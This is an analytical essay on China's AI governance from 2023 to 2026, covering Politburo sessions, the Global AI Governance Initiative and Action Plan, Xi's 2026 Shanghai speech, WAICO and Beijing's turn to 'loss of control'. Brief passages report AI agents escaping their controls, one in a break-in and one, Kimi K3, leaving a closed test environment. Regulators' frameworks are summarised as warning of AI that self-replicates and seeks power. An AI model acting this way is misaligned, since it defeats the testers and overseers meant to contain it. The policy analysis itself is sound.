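Analysts who noticed the risk paragraph disagreed about its importance. Singer expected regulation to follow soon and thought China's AI safety movement, though still a minority, was gaining influence. ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that Xi's wording resembled documents that a new Chinese AI safety association had circulated at a summit in Paris that February. One of the association's aims was to set early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

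Toner was more struck by how little had changed since earlier Party statements. The readout does not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. She took the choice of Zheng, whose field predates the current boom, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems. ChinaTalk's contributor drew a more hopeful conclusion from it, because Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, has also written about its dangers. Neither inference is very strong without the text of the lecture.

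Wagner and Zhou's middle position seems the best supported. They thought Xi had amplified China's existing policy on AI safety without redirecting it. The word "unprecedented" was new, but China's 2021 ethical norms and its February 2025 emergency plan already referred to similar systems for monitoring and response. The agencies that write AI standards also had detailed work plans before Xi spoke, so it was unclear whether his words would speed up their work. ChinaTalk's contributor, though optimistic about Xi's advisers, added that the Party's July 2024 promise of an AI safety supervision system had so far produced nothing substantial.

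The analysts also disagreed about what kind of race China was in. Loke believed Chinese leaders expected to compete with the United States by applying AI rather than racing towards AGI. Triolo concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, thought Beijing would tacitly support AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Bishop's comment on the spread of AI through the economy is close to Loke's view, though his remark about separate systems is closer to Triolo's. The readout supports Loke's view most directly, because its headline includes applications and its text does not mention AGI.

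### The internet session of November 2025

Seven months later, on November 28, 2025, the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet, with a lecture by law professor Shi Jianzhong. Xi said the online environment was improving but told every department to take political responsibility for managing it. He also wanted online platforms and people who run their own news accounts on services like WeChat to spread "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content that supports its message.

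In the introduction to its *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, CSET judged that the Party still worried about its ability to control online discussion. But it thought Xi appeared to see AI as "more of an enabler for than a threat to" that control.

This is a cautious judgement about a single speech, but it fits what Xi said in 2018, when he asked for AI in policing and government decision-making. The April 2025 readout doesn't mention policing, so it is only weak evidence that he had lost interest in using AI for political control. He may have chosen to talk about other uses of AI that day.

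## China's proposals for global AI governance, 2023 to 2026

Xi's April 2025 offer to help the Global South with AI was part of a diplomatic campaign he had started 18 months earlier. The campaign's main argument, that every country has a right to develop AI and no group of countries should hold the others back, has stayed nearly the same. Xi's statements about the dangers of AI have changed more, and in July 2026 he made his first known reference to people losing control of it.

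### The Global Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Global Initiative) on October 18, 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and lending abroad. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before, and Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit. China is unlikely to have written the Global Initiative in a day, though the timing made it look like a reply to Washington. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang traced its complaints to a position paper of November 2022, in which China denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology.

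The full English text is in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), which China's ambassador sent to the UN Secretary-General. The text addresses sovereignty near the top, stating that anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". It also calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. China opposed "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which clearly meant American export controls.

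China proposed testing AI systems and managing them in tiers by risk. It said developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China also asked major powers to be careful with military AI, and supported talks at the UN about a new international institution.

Huang thought the testing proposals left room for cooperation, because the United States, Britain and the European Union wanted similar things. He also noticed that the official English text used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", and suggested that Beijing might be moving away from safety and ethics towards more practical concerns. That inference is weak, because the Chinese word is *anquan* in both cases and one paragraph of the Global Initiative opens with a call to "put ethics first".

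His doubts about Beijing's sincerity have better support. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned China's own practices. ChinaTalk's editors added that China had recently blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, while asking the world to make AI open source.

Bishop put the Global Initiative second in that day's issue, *Belt and Road Forum concludes; Xi meets Putin; Q3 GDP* (Bishop, 2023). The first item was Xi's speech at the forum, in which Bishop noted some "oblique shots" at the United States. Non-subscribers can read that China has launched an AI initiative, but the free text ends before describing what the initiative contains.

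### The Action Plan

China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Its opening repeats Xi's statement to the Politburo that April that AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities and risks. Much of the rest concerns practical matters that the Global Initiative had barely addressed: clean power, data centres, shared data sets, common standards for computing power, and limits on AI's energy and water use.

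The safety proposals also became more specific. China wanted governments to share information about AI threats, work on emergency responses and recognise one another's safety assessments. It backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue. But the proposals included no deadlines or funding commitments.

The Action Plan drops some of the Global Initiative's sharper language. It replaces the attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures with a mild call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also omits the passages on terrorists and military AI, and replaces the sentence on human control with "controllability". China was probably trying to attract partners, and complaints about Washington would not have helped it win over governments that buy American chips.

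China limited its call for the free flow of technology to what is "non-sensitive", which lets each government decide what is too sensitive to share.

The two English versions of the Action Plan differ in the first paragraph on whether AI is, or can be, an international public good. The Chinese phrase 也可以是 means "can also be", which Sinocism's 2025 translation renders as "can also serve as". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) omits "can" and states that AI is an international public good.

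The difference matters for the argument about chips, because a government that restricts exports is withholding something that belongs to everyone if AI already is a public good, but if AI only can be one, the outcome depends on what governments do, including China's. Sinocism's version is the accurate one, and a year later the People's Daily was still asking how AI could become a public good. The ministry's translators may just have wanted a smoother sentence, but most foreign diplomats will have read the ministry's version.

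### Oil and water

Three days before the 2026 conference, the People's Daily published a commentary, which Sinocism translated. The byline, Huan Yu Ping (2026), is apparently a pen name, since it sounds like the Chinese for "world commentary". The commentary contrasts "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce resources to fence off, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as something that should circulate. It cites Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity, under 1 percent, as evidence of what happens without sharing.

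The commentary accuses "certain countries", without naming them, of using governance to protect their competitive advantage. It is also blunter than the Global Initiative, which it promotes. The writer says the initiative opposes using AI to seek hegemony, but the English text China sent to the UN does not use that word.

Sinocism's version is a Claude translation that the newsletter edited. It explains two Chinese idioms in brackets, but one explanation is unfinished and breaks off after a dash.

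### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi had never attended WAIC before July 17, 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). He opened with the history of AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and then asked four questions. The official English comes from Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Three of the questions, leaving out the one on ethics, read as follows in the two versions:

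| Chinese | Official English | Sinocism's edited Claude translation |
|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考,人类如何与之相处? | "How to get along with thinking machines?" | "When machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?" |
| 当算法参与决策,安全如何保障? | "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" | "When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?" |
| 当鸿沟不断拉大,普惠如何实现? | "How to realize AI for all when the divide keeps widening?" | "When the divide keeps widening, how is inclusive benefit to be achieved?" |

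Each Chinese question begins with "when", and Sinocism's translation keeps that pattern. It also keeps the idea that machines are beginning to think, whereas the official English implies that they already do. In the second question, Sinocism translates *anquan* as "safety" and the official English uses "security". "Safety" seems slightly better, because the worry is about algorithms making decisions, not attackers. The official English is better on the last question, since Sinocism's "inclusive benefit" is not natural English.

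Xi then said that countries should encourage open source and use AI throughout their economies. He said that AI should be "secure and controllable" and should not erode the diversity of civilisations. He also asked governments to agree soon on a global framework, with an important role for the UN, and to prevent a "new historical injustice" to the Global South.

His point about civilisations is the easiest to doubt. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting, for example, the language model that Taiwan is building with local government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters.

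In his second point, on safety, Xi asked governments to take "inherent and secondary" risks seriously and to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". In the same paragraph, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took this as criticism of American limits on sharing technology. Safety and national security are more closely linked in Chinese than in English, because the word for "safety", *anquan*, is also part of the term for "national security" (国家安全).

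In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure.

Xi's offers to developing countries were more concrete than anything in the Action Plan. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, a small number for the whole developing world. It would also develop AI application centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

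He also valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. That would meet the 2017 Plan's 2030 target years early, if officials are still counting the same companies.

### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day China released the Action Plan, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported. A year later, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO is headquartered. The agreement's stated aim is "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, the same three adjectives Xi used with the Politburo in April 2025.

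In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of the Global Initiative. But in 2023 China had supported discussing an institution within the UN, where it would have had to bargain with the United States and Europe. WAICO is separate from the UN, and China chose whom to invite first.

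All 29 founders belong to the Global South, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), which counts Russia as part of it. The founders also include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and Pakistan. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly with other Global South countries. The US chip rule of November 2026 probably made China's argument about exclusion more convincing in Indonesia, Brazil and Malaysia.

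In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI. China's earlier attempts at technology governance organisations had mostly disappointed, but she thought this offer was more attractive because many governments cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not help write. She wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she was convinced. Singapore, whose membership would be much more persuasive, was considering an invitation in September.

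### How open the models will stay

China's strongest selling point with these governments is its open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Beijing-based Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke examined Xi's openness as a strategy for competing with the United States in technology.

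Schaefer saw two pressures against open source. Training the best models is expensive, so companies need the revenue that closed models bring, and more capable open models are more dangerous to release. She concluded from Xi's speech that China was not ready to give up open source yet.

The day after the speech, however, *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) cited reports that Chinese regulators were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with "water-flow thinking", though they would fit the Action Plan's exception for sensitive technology.

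An incident that July also supported the case for open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls. It had found more tightly restricted American models less useful for the work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report.

### "Loss of control"

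Near the end of the Shanghai speech, Xi called for constantly improving measures to "forestall loss of control" (失控). His request to keep AI under human control repeated one China had made in the Global Initiative. This was the first time he had named loss of control, though his regulators had done so before.

In September 2024 a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second edition, a year later, added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked these risks to human survival.

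As far as is publicly known, Xi first used the term at the Politburo's study session of January 30, 2026, which covered "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robots with AI. In the readout, which CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks".

About four months later Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, published his remarks in full. In the Chinese text, Xi calls for monitoring, warning and emergency systems to deal in advance with "technology getting out of control" (技术失控), ethical failures and the abuse of data. Sinocism's translation, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), also includes his admission that China has "no shortage of shortcomings and weak spots". The readout includes neither the admission nor the named risks.

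This is a reason not to read too much into what a readout omits. Xi may also have described specific AI dangers to the Politburo in April 2025, and editors may have cut them from the readout. His January remarks, however, were about technology in general.

On July 8 Xi addressed about 4,300 people at a national science conference in Beijing. He said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming increasingly apparent, and asked for clearer ethical standards and better early warning. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* has the passage in Chinese and English, and it does not mention loss of control. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described his change in tone as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That slightly overstates the change, because a double-edged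 sword is a stock image and ethics and security came last among his six points.

*Xi on Science and Technology; PBoC Q2 Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (Bishop, 2026), that day's issue, led with the speech. Bishop put a quotation of Xi's call to recruit young scientists from overseas at the top, again placing competition before risk.

Xi's wording in Shanghai on July 17 was a real step. He applied "loss of control" specifically to AI, and he said it in front of foreign leaders, so no editor could quietly remove it.

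### What Xi meant by it

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, thought the phrase probably referred to AI systems misbehaving. She was less sure that Xi shared the worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people want. His mention of "inherent" risks could refer to flaws in the models. But an essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech defined human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power.

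Her caution is reasonable, since Xi did not define the term. The regulators did, and the AI they describe, which copies itself and seeks power, is close to what alignment researchers fear. Xi's speechwriters could draw on two editions of the regulators' framework, so it seems more likely than not that he meant something similar.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She noted that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, whereas Xi now gave it a prominent place. She argued that China could treat dangerous models as a distant problem while its own lagged behind, but now that they are close to the best, it needs to show foreign customers and governments that it takes their concerns seriously. China soon had a more direct reason to worry when, in August, Kimi K3 got out of a closed environment in which Britain's AI Security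 Institute was testing it.

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is much harsher. It describes Beijing's efforts as "largely self-serving", a way to catch up in AI and export illiberal values. The Global Initiative's language on sovereignty and "social systems" supports part of this view, because it would protect censorship from foreign criticism. But a government can promote itself and also fear the technology. Lu's explanation also relies on self-interest, and she left open whether the shift was opportunistic.

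### Rules and statements since the speech

Schaefer predicted that the speech would lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release. Regulators were already moving in that direction. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to be able to detect and block improper behaviour and recover from it. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions to the user. In August Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

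In September China published a third edition of the safety framework. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself more capable. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said that regulators had shifted their focus that year from what AI says to what it does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). This lends Schaefer some support, but a framework is not a law, and Lu had noted in July that China still asked little of the companies that build the underlying models.

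Political control remains a large part of what officials mean by risk. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen's September essay listed six main dangers from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime.

Beijing also refused to slow its AI development. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing the most advanced AI worldwide and said this would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to continue the chip controls and keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible, so he was asking Beijing to accept staying behind. The Foreign Ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

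Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI nonetheless thought that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assumed. Wang had a more practical concern, that neither government seemed prepared for a loss of control.
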